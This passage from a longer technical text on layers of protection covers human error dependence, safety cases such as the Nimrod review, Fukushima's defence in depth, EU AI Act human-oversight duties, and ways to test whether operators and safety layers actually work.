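The consultants call both slight fatigue and procedures of this quality normal for the process industry. They allow no credit if the HEP exceeds 0.1, so by their method an operator in normal conditions who practises once a year does not qualify. A slightly tired operator who has practised once in ten years does not qualify either, even with perfect procedures. The multipliers are too rough to support the exact values, but the method implies that the usual credit of 0.1 requires frequent practice and good working conditions.

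### When one error makes the next more likely

The best-known method for combining human errors comes from the THERP handbook, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for American nuclear plants in 1983. THERP stands for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are versions of one:

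*P*(second task fails, given that the first failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the HEP of the second task on its own, and *a* is the degree of dependence. The structure resembles the beta-factor model for machines. The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The results below assume that each task has an HEP of 0.01.

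| Dependence | *a* | Chance of the second error after the first | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 15 in 10,000 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.5 | 50 in 10,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 in 10,000 |

The chance of the second error can never be lower than *a*, which limits how much a second person can reduce failures, however careful they are. A second check reduces failures by a factor of at most 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence. The two operators who supposedly failed together once in a million times would fail together about 50 times in a million at low dependence and about 500 at high dependence.

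The values of *a* were assumptions. Yang and Park write that the values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

To estimate *a*, Yang and Park used records of students starting up a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, above the handbook's values for low and moderate dependence. These estimates are probably too high. Every pair had one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also set *k* at 0.001, far below the students' failure rate on some actions. In one pair, the students failed the second action 53% of the time after failing the first, so the estimated dependence was also 53%. But they failed the second action on a third of all trials, and setting *k* to that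 rate would lower the estimate to about 30%. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary, and it mainly shows how to obtain better values.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that the formulas can break the laws of probability. If one event has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.04, they can occur together at most 4% of the time, but complete dependence in THERP gives 70%. These figures conflict only if 0.04 is the second event's overall probability. If it is the probability when nothing has gone wrong before, as *k* is in the handbook, the overall probability is higher and the conflict disappears. Their objection that THERP leaves out negative dependence is stronger. For example, an operator who notices that they have failed to start one pump may take more care with the next.

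Multiplying the probabilities of several human errors can give a result too small to believe, even after a correction for dependence. Nuclear analysts therefore often set a minimum joint probability, commonly 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and use it whenever the calculated probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence is smaller. The four probabilities in company D's example multiply to less than 1 in 100 million per delivery, so a minimum of 1 in 100,000 would raise the result more than a thousandfold. The minimum allows for shared causes that nobody thought to model, such as a misleading procedure that everyone follows. Analysts have to set it by judgement, because joint failures this rare leave too few records to check it against.

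### The French method and American practice

In *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (Omega 20, 2009), the French institute for industrial risks, INERIS, gives engineers without training in human factors a method for scoring a person as a barrier. The barrier must first be independent of the initiating event, feasible and fast enough. It then starts at confidence level 2, a hundredfold reduction in risk. A working group that includes the operators visits the site and deducts up to two points from that level for each of detection, diagnosis and action. A barrier that ends at level 1 reduces risk tenfold, and one at level 0 gets no credit.

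A barrier loses one point if the operator has to pick out the alarm among a limited number of other signals. If the diagnosis and action are easy, it ends at level 1, the same as the usual American credit. An alarm buried among many others takes off two points and removes all credit, even if the operator would know exactly what to do after noticing it. Ambiguous information can also take off two points. One weak step in the person's task is therefore enough to remove the barrier's credit, whereas a standard PFD of 0.1 doesn't show which step is weak.

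Omega 20 allows up to a hundredfold reduction for one operator, while Bridges and colleagues allow at most tenfold. French government guidance of the time also set a tenfold limit for the operator running the process, unless the site had a particular justification.

When one operator serves two barriers with the same function, INERIS counts only the barrier with the lower level. For the tank with a gauge and an alarm, this leaves one tenfold reduction and gives the correct 0.01 spills a year. INERIS makes an exception if the operator checks something before the dangerous activity begins and later responds to an accident already under way. Both barriers could therefore count if an operator measures the space in a tank before a delivery and answers the alarm hours later.

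The American rule would deny credit for the alarm if the operator's wrong measurement had caused the overfill. The French exception makes sense for a momentary slip, such as misreading a digit, which the operator is unlikely to repeat. The American rule is safer when the operator has a mistaken belief about the tank, because the same belief can lead the operator to think the alarm is false.

INERIS is also cautious about two people making the same check. If a production operator tests the acidity of a chemical mixture and a laboratory then tests it again, the second test may add one confidence level, up to a maximum of 3. The levels for the two tests are not simply added together, because people who trust each other may informally agree on who really does the checking.

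### How thin the data are

Bridges and colleagues consider a site's own data the best support for a human error probability (HEP). They report drills at three chemical sites, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, in which a supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests, which covered 12 alarms. They took between 2 and 7 minutes on average and had 10 to 30 minutes to respond.

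With no failures in 98 tests, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, if the alarms are similar enough to pool. For a single alarm, ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The consultants suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event. That has no effect here because the observed rate is zero, but doubling the 3% limit gives 6%, which is still better than the usual 10%.

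The drills are therefore good evidence that trained operators know how to respond to these alarms. But the consultants acknowledge that the drills could not measure how often people miss an alarm, because the operators learned of it from the card. The experiments on vigilance and rare targets suggest that a person who has waited years for a demand is most likely to fail by not noticing the alarm.

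Chambers and Pearson point out that an operator's reliability can change from hour to hour, so a long-term average from historical records may be a poor estimate of it on a particular night. A good record also reflects the precautions already in place, so an analyst who credits those precautions separately counts them twice.

McLeod questions whether a number can establish that a person works as a safety layer. He cites doubts about the validity of the data behind human error probabilities (HEPs) and proposes that companies also write down what they intend and expect of people. Designers can arrange what they intend, such as a clear label on a valve, but can only assume what they expect, such as an operator stopping work when in doubt. Independence is hard to achieve even with different people in each role, because a bonus scheme that rewards production over safety can weaken all of them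 at once.

In one of his examples, a team was pumping nitrogen into a pipeline through a launcher, a chamber for inserting inspection tools. A closed valve blocked the pipeline, so pressure built up in the launcher. The launcher could withstand 350 pounds per square inch, but the automatic trip on the nitrogen truck was set at 6,000. The launcher's gauge went up only to 100, and its needle swung almost at once past the end of the scale to zero. The team concluded that no nitrogen was flowing and asked for more pressure, and the launcher failed within two minutes.

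The team had held a safety review before starting, and the company could reasonably have expected them to stop if they had any doubt. An analyst might have counted both the review and the team's willingness to stop as safeguards. But the team believed the gauge, so they had no doubt.

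## What safety cases and regulators accept as a layer

The numbers from a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) often go into a safety case, a larger document in which a company argues that a plant or vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator then decides whether to accept the argument, including its claims about people.

### From claims to evidence

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to contain claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. One claim might be that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, includes calculations, test results, operating experience and data on human performance as evidence.

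*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an assurance case's argument as a hierarchy of steps, each supporting one claim with evidence or smaller claims. Most steps are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely but leaves some doubt.

A safety case for the fuel tank could claim that two barriers prevent fuel from escaping, citing the cut-off's yearly test certificates and the operator's training record as evidence. Both documents may be accurate, but the technician tested the cut-off by raising the float, which simulates an overfill, not a leak. The training record shows that the operator attended a course, but not whether they would notice a slow leak.

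The consultancy Adelard bases its method for writing safety cases on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used the word "warrant" for the general rule that connects facts to a claim. Safety cases often leave their warrants unstated. For the tank, the warrant would be that a switch that passes its yearly test will stop fuel from escaping. Anyone who writes this down can see that it is false for leaks. At Buncefield it was also false for overfills, because the switch could pass its test and then be left disabled.

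A safety argument can also fail because it leaves out a case. In Rushby's example, an engineer argues that an aircraft component is safe by showing that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode. Similarly, showing that every hazard on a list has two barriers proves little if the list is incomplete.

In a large safety case, one team may reuse a claim that another team has justified. Rushby warns that both teams must give the claim the same meaning and apply it in the same conditions, and he found that the common notations and tools had no check for this. For example, one team could show that the tank's cut-off is effective against overfills, and another could then cite "the cut-off is effective" in its analysis of leaks, though no one has shown that it works against them.

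### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct.

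In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that the Nimrod's crew could not reach the compartment where the fuel caught fire and that it had no automatic fire suppression, so nothing on the aircraft could stop the fire once it started. Safety depended on keeping fuel away from the duct, but design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had made it more likely that fuel would reach it.

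The Ministry of Defence began to require safety cases for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, describes what happened to hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct.

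BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, said they had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable". He acknowledged that a higher grade would have required further action. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression there.

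The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An accident-free record is weak evidence about a rare fire, and the Nimrod had changed during those years. Its permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the air force had flown the ageing fleet harder since the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from conditions where the most likely cause of the fire was absent or less common. There had also been warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

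The organisation chart showed three bodies checking the safety case, but the project team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Sagan called the same behaviour among guards shirking. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, because the fuel couplings and the hot duct were in the same compartment, and an engineer could have seen the danger before any accident. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but proposed calling them "risk cases", having the armed services rather than contractors write them, and giving operators and maintainers a major role.

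He also warned about the diagrams in many safety cases. These often begin with the goal of showing that the system is safe, which can lead the writer to look for support for a conclusion already chosen. Some of the diagrams he saw were yards long. He agreed with the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that the number of boxes in a diagram does not show the quality of its argument.

### Fukushima and the levels of defence

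Nuclear regulators arrange barriers into five levels of defence in depth, each of which is supposed to deal with events that get past the one before. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a tsunami on 11 March 2011 damaged several levels at once.

| Level | Purpose | At reactors 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through sound design and operation | The sea defences were too low for the tsunami |
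| 2 | Detect and correct departures from normal operation | The earthquake cut the outside power supply |
| 3 | Control the accidents for which engineers designed the plant | The reactors shut down, but flooding disabled the emergency power that most cooling systems needed |
| 4 | Limit the damage from a severe accident | Staff struggled to add water and release pressure without power and reliable instruments |
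| 5 | Protect the public from released radioactivity | The nearby emergency centre also lost power and communications, and staff later abandoned it |

The reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, and emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a wave roughly 14 metres high reached buildings on ground 10 metres above the sea. It flooded generators and switchboards, and at reactors 1 and 2 it also disabled the batteries. The operators worked in the dark and connected car batteries to some instruments to read them. They were the last barrier against a meltdown, but the flood had left them without the information and equipment they needed. The fuel melted in all three reactors.

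One generator at reactor 6 survived because it was located higher up and was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Staff used it to power reactors 5 and 6 and brought both to a safe shutdown. Its different design and location provided protection against the flood that similar generators in low-lying buildings did not.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, as revised in 2016, require the levels of defence to be independent "as far as is practicable". In particular, equipment for limiting a meltdown should be as independent as practicable of the safety systems meant to prevent one. The qualification leaves room for judgement, since all the levels at a site share the same ground and often the same staff.

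British guidance ties the required protection to how often a hazard is likely to occur. Under ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), an internal fault expected more than once in 100,000 years, or an external event expected more than once in 10,000 years, may fall within the plant's design basis, depending on its consequences. The safety systems must then work despite any single failure. If they need a combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, ONR expects at least two redundant ways to do the job, with no common dependencies in their services and connections. The company must also show that the probability of common cause failure is small compared with the claimed PFD.

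These demanding rules depend on the estimated frequency of the hazard. If an analyst wrongly estimates that a flood will occur once in 50,000 years, the plant may avoid some of the requirements for a hazard that could disable several layers. Analysts can also make a hazard look rarer by dividing it up, which ONR calls "salami slicing". For a serious off-site release, ONR generally expects no special safety system if the system would be needed less than once in 10 million years, provided that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable. A fault expected once in a million years is above that limit. If analysts split it into 20 equally likely variants, each expected once in 20 million years, it would appear to fall below the limit. ONR therefore tells inspectors to add together all the faults that need the same protection.

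### When an operator counts as a safety system

ONR defines a safety system as one that responds to a fault to protect against a radiological consequence. The definition covers detection, decision and action, along with supporting services such as power, testing and maintenance. A safety system can include people, although ONR prefers engineered systems where they are reasonably practicable. If an alarm shows that a reading has left its expected range and an operator takes the necessary safety action, ONR treats the arrangement as a safety system, whereas an operator's response to a reading still within its normal range is ordinary control.

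A long-standing rule of thumb in British nuclear practice is that protection should start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. A safety case can more readily take credit for operator actions after that. Under this rule, the Tempe operator and the Lion Air pilots would not count as a layer, but having 30 minutes does not help an operator who has no sign that anything is wrong.

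ONR's definition of "safety system" sets no standard of reliability, so the company has to support its claims separately. ONR lists poorly supported claims about an operator's "appropriate and timely action" as one symptom of a weak safety case. It also warns against relying too heavily on administrative controls or probabilities to make up for weak engineering.

An analyst can also count a layer that isn't on the diagram. In ONR's example, a worker enters a shielded room that may contain radioactive material, and a radiation monitor checks the room first. If the analyst counts only the times when the monitor has already failed, the demand looks rarer, but nobody has to examine whether the monitor shares a power supply or a technician with the other layers. ONR wants the analyst to start with the worker's attempt to enter and treat the monitor as a safety system. Some of the British fuel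 depots may have made a similar mistake with their operators' monitoring.

### A second channel that may be perfect

The reactor at Sizewell B in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of software, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) had to be no more than 1 in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor cannot multiply the two PFDs to get the probability that both systems fail, because the demands that are hard for one may also be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby found a different pair of probabilities that can be multiplied.

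The assessor estimates *p*A, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the complex channel, A, and *p*B, the probability that the simple channel, B, contains any design fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel without such a fault "perfect". They leave out random hardware failures, which engineers can add separately.

The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. Then

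*P*(both fail) ≤ *P*(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B

Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a particular demand does not change the probability that B contains a fault, provided the assessor already knows *p*A and *p*B. An ordinary PFD for B could not replace *p*B here, because B's chance of failing depends on how hard the demand is.

Suppose that A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect. The pair then fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, averaged over the uncertainty about B. If B instead failed on 1 demand in 100, and those failures included every demand on which A failed, the pair would fail on 1 demand in 1,000.

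However, the average can mislead. With these numbers, there is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails through a design fault, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the pair may be no better than A alone. If ten plants use the same design for B, the design is either perfect in all of them or imperfect in all of them, so building more plants does not spread the risk.

In practice, the assessor doesn't know *p*A or *p*B exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the plant needed, the assessor should wonder whether B's developers made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate probability, *C*, and assume that both channels fail whenever a shared problem exists:

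*P*(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

*P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared problem. With *C* at 1 in 100,000 and the other values as before, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Lowering *P*A and *P*B to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. British assessors often refuse to accept claims below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, partly because such doubts never completely disappear.

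An assessor who uses this method must therefore believe that tests of A resemble real demands, that B is simple enough for analysis to find its faults, and that *C* covers the shared problems. Evidence for B could include a mathematical proof that the design meets its safety requirement. One failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and the company would have to replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a *P*B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience in estimating it.

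The credit a layer earns also depends on the safety requirement. A float switch might prevent overfills perfectly, but it cannot detect leaks, so it is certainly imperfect if the requirement is to prevent fuel from escaping. *P*B is then 1, and the switch earns no credit in the multiplication. A requirement that mentions only overfills would hide this problem.

The method could in principle apply to a person, but only as channel A, since nobody could reasonably claim that an operator will never make a mistake. An operator with a PFD of 1 in 10 and a simple automatic channel with a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect would fail together on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, plus *C*. The assessor would have to measure the operator's PFD with the automatic channel in place, because people may become less careful once they know it is there.

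### When every part works as designed

Nancy Leveson objects more broadly to counting barriers because an accident can happen without any of them failing. Parts that each meet their specification can still interact unsafely, and adding barriers can create more such interactions.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 incident that illustrates her point. In February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The chosen computer calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device measured the fuel independently and could raise a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed.

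The fuel computers had faults, but the independent warning was missing because the warning computer worked as designed. The designers may have wanted to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer could judge the fuel level more accurately than the independent device. A reliability test of the fuel sensor would not have revealed the problem. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Investigators recommended letting the independent device always trigger the warning.

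Leveson's alternative, called STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each process and what information the controller receives, then asks how each command could be dangerous if it were missing, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon. For the A340, the analyst would ask when a missing low-fuel warning could cause harm and why the warning computer might fail to issue it. For the 737 MAX, the analyst would ask what happens if MCAS lowers the nose because of a false reading.

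STPA can identify situations in which a layer would be absent or would do harm, but it does not provide failure probabilities. A barrier analysis can then estimate how much protection remains in those situations. The order matters because a barrier analysis that starts with an incomplete list of situations will leave the missing ones out of its calculations.

Leveson also criticises safety cases themselves, including in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main concerns is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. Haddon-Cave similarly criticised the people responsible for the Nimrod for assuming it was safe. *NYTimes*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, argues that reviewers can have the same bias, that regulators would need an impractical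 level of expertise to judge every safety case individually, and that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Rushby points out that prescriptive rules are based on past experience and do little to anticipate new kinds of failure. A rule that grew out of accidents may well protect people from a familiar hazard better than a new argument would, but there may be no such rule for a hazard nobody has seen before, so someone has to argue from the design. The Nimrod fire fell between these two cases, because engineers understood leaking fuel and hot pipes but the people checking this aircraft didn't look hard enough.

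### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

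The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on an AI system's remote identification of a person from biometric data, such as a face, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. The law allows exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. Separate checks should reduce the shirking that experiments found in pairs, but the same blurred photograph may still mislead both people. The text does not require anyone to measure how often that happens.

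Article 14 also does not set a maximum miss rate for overseers, or expressly require a provider to stage rare failures and record whether people catch them. Providers must document their assessment of the oversight measures, and the Act requires testing of high-risk systems in general. A strict regulator could use these duties to ask for such evidence, but a provider could also point to a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias to show compliance. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and they still did much worse when the advice was wrong. ONR comes closer to asking for this evidence in its guidance, because it expects companies to support their claims about human performance as well as give people the means to intervene.

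German law on driverless vehicles makes safety depend less on a person. A remote "technical supervisor" can switch a vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state if its radio link fails. It cannot rely on the supervisor to notice an emergency that develops in seconds, the way Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its safety driver. The supervisor can make decisions that allow more time, such as whether a stopped vehicle may cross a solid line to get around an obstacle.

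## How to test whether a layer is live and how to add a real one

A barrier diagram hides pseudo-redundancy because one drawing covers every hazard. An engineer can expose it by redrawing the diagram as a table, with a row for each class of hazard and a column for each layer. Each cell records whether the layer is in service, whether it can detect that class of hazard, whether it acts in time, and whether it depends on another layer.

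Suppose the fuel tank's diagram shows an automatic cut-off, an operator who watches the gauge, and a patrol that walks round the tank every four hours. The operator compares the pumped volume with the gauge once an hour. At night, one employee does both the operator's job and the patrol. An overfilling tank spills 20 minutes after the high-level alarm. Fuel leaking through the floor takes 12 hours to reach a stream, and the only way to stop the leak is to empty the tank, which takes two hours.

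| Hazard | Automatic cut-off | Operator at the gauge | Patrol | Independent live barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfill (routine) | In service; detects it; acts within a minute; has its own float and wiring | In service; detects it; needs 17 of the 20 minutes; does not use the float | In service; could see it; may arrive up to 4 hours later; same person as the operator | 2 |
| Leak through the floor (rare) | In service; cannot detect it | In service; can detect it; needs up to 3 of the 12 hours; does not use the float | In service; can smell it; needs up to 6 of the 12 hours; same person as the operator | 1 |

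Both rows have a nominal redundancy of three. Counting only one barrier against leaks slightly understates the protection, because the patrol could still find a leak if the gauge had stuck. But if the employee is ill or asleep, both human layers fail. A second employee on the patrol would raise the count to two.

The entries hold only for a particular moment. If a technician disconnects the cut-off for repairs, the count of live layers against overfill falls to one. If faster pumping also leaves the operator with less than 17 minutes, the count falls to zero, even though the diagram has not changed.

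Choosing the rows is harder than filling in the cells. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. A table based on that analysis would have had a row for helium releases, but its entries would have described a smaller release. Hazards of the same kind need separate rows if their size or speed could change what a layer can do.

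### Full and partial proof tests

A full proof test runs from the sensor to the final action. For the cut-off, the technician lifts the float with liquid, watches the valve close and checks that no fuel gets past it. The technician also has to time the response, because a failing component may slow a layer beyond the time the process allows (Valve Magazine, 2017). A test signal sent straight to a pressure sensor will miss a fault in the connection between the process and the sensor, such as a pipe blocked by sludge.

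Many plants can run a full test only when they shut down, which may be once in several years. Between shutdowns, technicians can move a valve part of the way without stopping the process. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* shows, with illustrative numbers, what this achieves for a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year.

| Failure | Rate per year | Does the partial test find it? |
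|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

With a full test every four years and no partial tests, the *λτ*/2 rule gives an average PFD of 0.032. Partial tests every three months lower it to 0.015, about what a full test every two years would achieve. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the failures they miss stay hidden until the next full test. An analyst who assumed the quarterly tests found every failure would calculate 0.002, less than a seventh of the correct figure.

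The partial tests also don't change how long the other faults can stay hidden. HSE therefore advises that demands should be much rarer than full tests. If this valve faced a demand every four years, real emergencies would reveal its hidden faults about as often as technicians did. Operations Engineer, a trade magazine, recommends combining tests, including moving the valve partway, overhauling it to check that it seals, and testing supporting systems.

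### Displays of bypassed layers

A proof test shows that a layer worked on the day of the test. Between tests, a control room display can list every safety system that is bypassed or out of order.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring such displays at older nuclear plants that had not committed to having them. It put the installation cost at $644,500 per plant and assumed that the displays would reduce operator error by about 2% on average. That reduction would lower the frequency of a core melt by less than one in a million per year at the two reactors the NRC used as examples. The NRC closed the matter without adding requirements.

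The 2% was an assumption, and the NRC warned that the real improvement could vary widely. The result might also differ at a fuel depot, where adding an indicator light is much cheaper than running cables through a nuclear plant. At Buncefield, a display could have reminded every shift that Tank 911 had no high-level switch. Nobody had deliberately bypassed the switch on Tank 912, so the display would have shown it as disabled only if someone had fitted a sensor to the test lever.

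### Hidden tests of the person

A person's overall success rate mostly reflects routine hazards, so it can't be used as their success rate for rare ones. A better trial uses only cases that the automation has missed, either taken from past records or staged. The 2004 mammography experiment came close, since the computer had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The automation has to run as usual during the trial, because the lack of an alarm is part of what misleads people.

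A site needs 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 10% of such cases. Running all 29 tests in one afternoon would make the hazard common and hide the low-prevalence effect. At one unannounced test a fortnight, the full set would take just over a year.

Airports can test their screeners much faster, using threat image projection systems that add stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was an inserted image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added an image to about 3% of bags.

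Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict detection of real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the inserted images. The scores therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find, because the inserted images were easier on average.

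Screeners did much worse on the most difficult covert tests. In the baseline case of the researchers' statistical model, a screener with an average score finds about 82% of items in the easiest tests and 35% in the hardest. Some of this gap may be artificial, because the airport reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the results and may have rated missed items as harder. Even so, a good average score doesn't guarantee good performance on the hardest items.

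Comparing screeners with even modest reliability took about 100 inserted images per screener, and 189 by the last six months, when more screeners had scores near the maximum. An operator given one hidden test every two weeks would need almost four years to reach 100, so an industrial site can get a useful estimate for a whole team long before it can rank individual operators.

Inserted images also have side effects. Screeners may relax after seeing a message that a bag contains no inserted image, although it could still contain a real bomb. They may also recognise repeated images. At this airport, each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

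Some inserted images also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search for threats in a set that included 600 images from an airport's system. In about one in six of those 600, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items in the bag or tray, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without this clue. The effect is small enough for the system to remain useful.

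### Whether the tests and practice improve detection

Inserted targets can also help people find real ones, according to laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. When the researchers mixed in extra screens with known targets and gave feedback on them, detection on the ordinary screens rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not change significantly.

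This benefit depended on which targets the researchers inserted. In another experiment, some students saw extra screens with only one of the two letters, and they did not get better at detecting the other letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain the result. Hidden overfill tests may therefore not help an operator notice leaks, and testers cannot insert hazards that no one has thought of.

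Feedback can also make people more reluctant to report rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which feedback after every case had this effect, because it nearly always confirmed that nothing was there. This is a reason to give operators feedback on hidden tests but not on every uneventful check.

Simulator practice is better suited to teaching operators how to respond to an emergency than how to notice one, because an operator who walks into a simulator expects an emergency. The operators in the alarm drills at three chemical sites also knew that a drill had begun. The consultants' multipliers for practice imply a large benefit from yearly sessions, but those multipliers are planning estimates, not trial results.

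A simulator also has to reproduce the cause of the failure and the confusion it creates, which Boeing's tests of MCAS did not. Hidden tests and simulator sessions can complement each other, because hidden tests measure whether operators notice a problem and simulator sessions measure whether they can then deal with it.

### Remedies and what they cost

If the tests show that the person is a weak last barrier, the site can add another barrier or make the person's task easier. In the earlier hypothetical plant, class B hazards arise once every ten years, and the person, who is the only barrier against them, misses half. The effects below are also hypothetical.

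| Remedy | Assumed effect on class B | Class B accidents a year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The person misses 50% | 0.05 | |
| Automatic layer designed for class B | The new layer misses 10%, independently of the person | 0.005 | Equipment, testing and false trips |
| Slower process | With more time, the person misses 20% | 0.02 | Lost production |
| Safe default | The process stops unless the person confirms that all is well; the person wrongly confirms 10% of the time | 0.01 | Stops whenever the person is merely busy |
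| No credit for the person | None | 0.05 | The site has to find protection elsewhere |

The automatic layer looks best here, but its result depends on its misses being independent of the person's. If the person also misses every hazard that the layer misses, the rate is 0.01 instead of 0.005. On the tank, software that compares the pumped volume with the gauge reading could detect leaks, but a stuck gauge would mislead both the software and the operator. A fuel sensor under the floor avoids this problem. Similarly, Sakharov describes how the safety system of ATLAS, one of the LHC's large detectors, can shut down equipment independently of the system that normally controls the detector.

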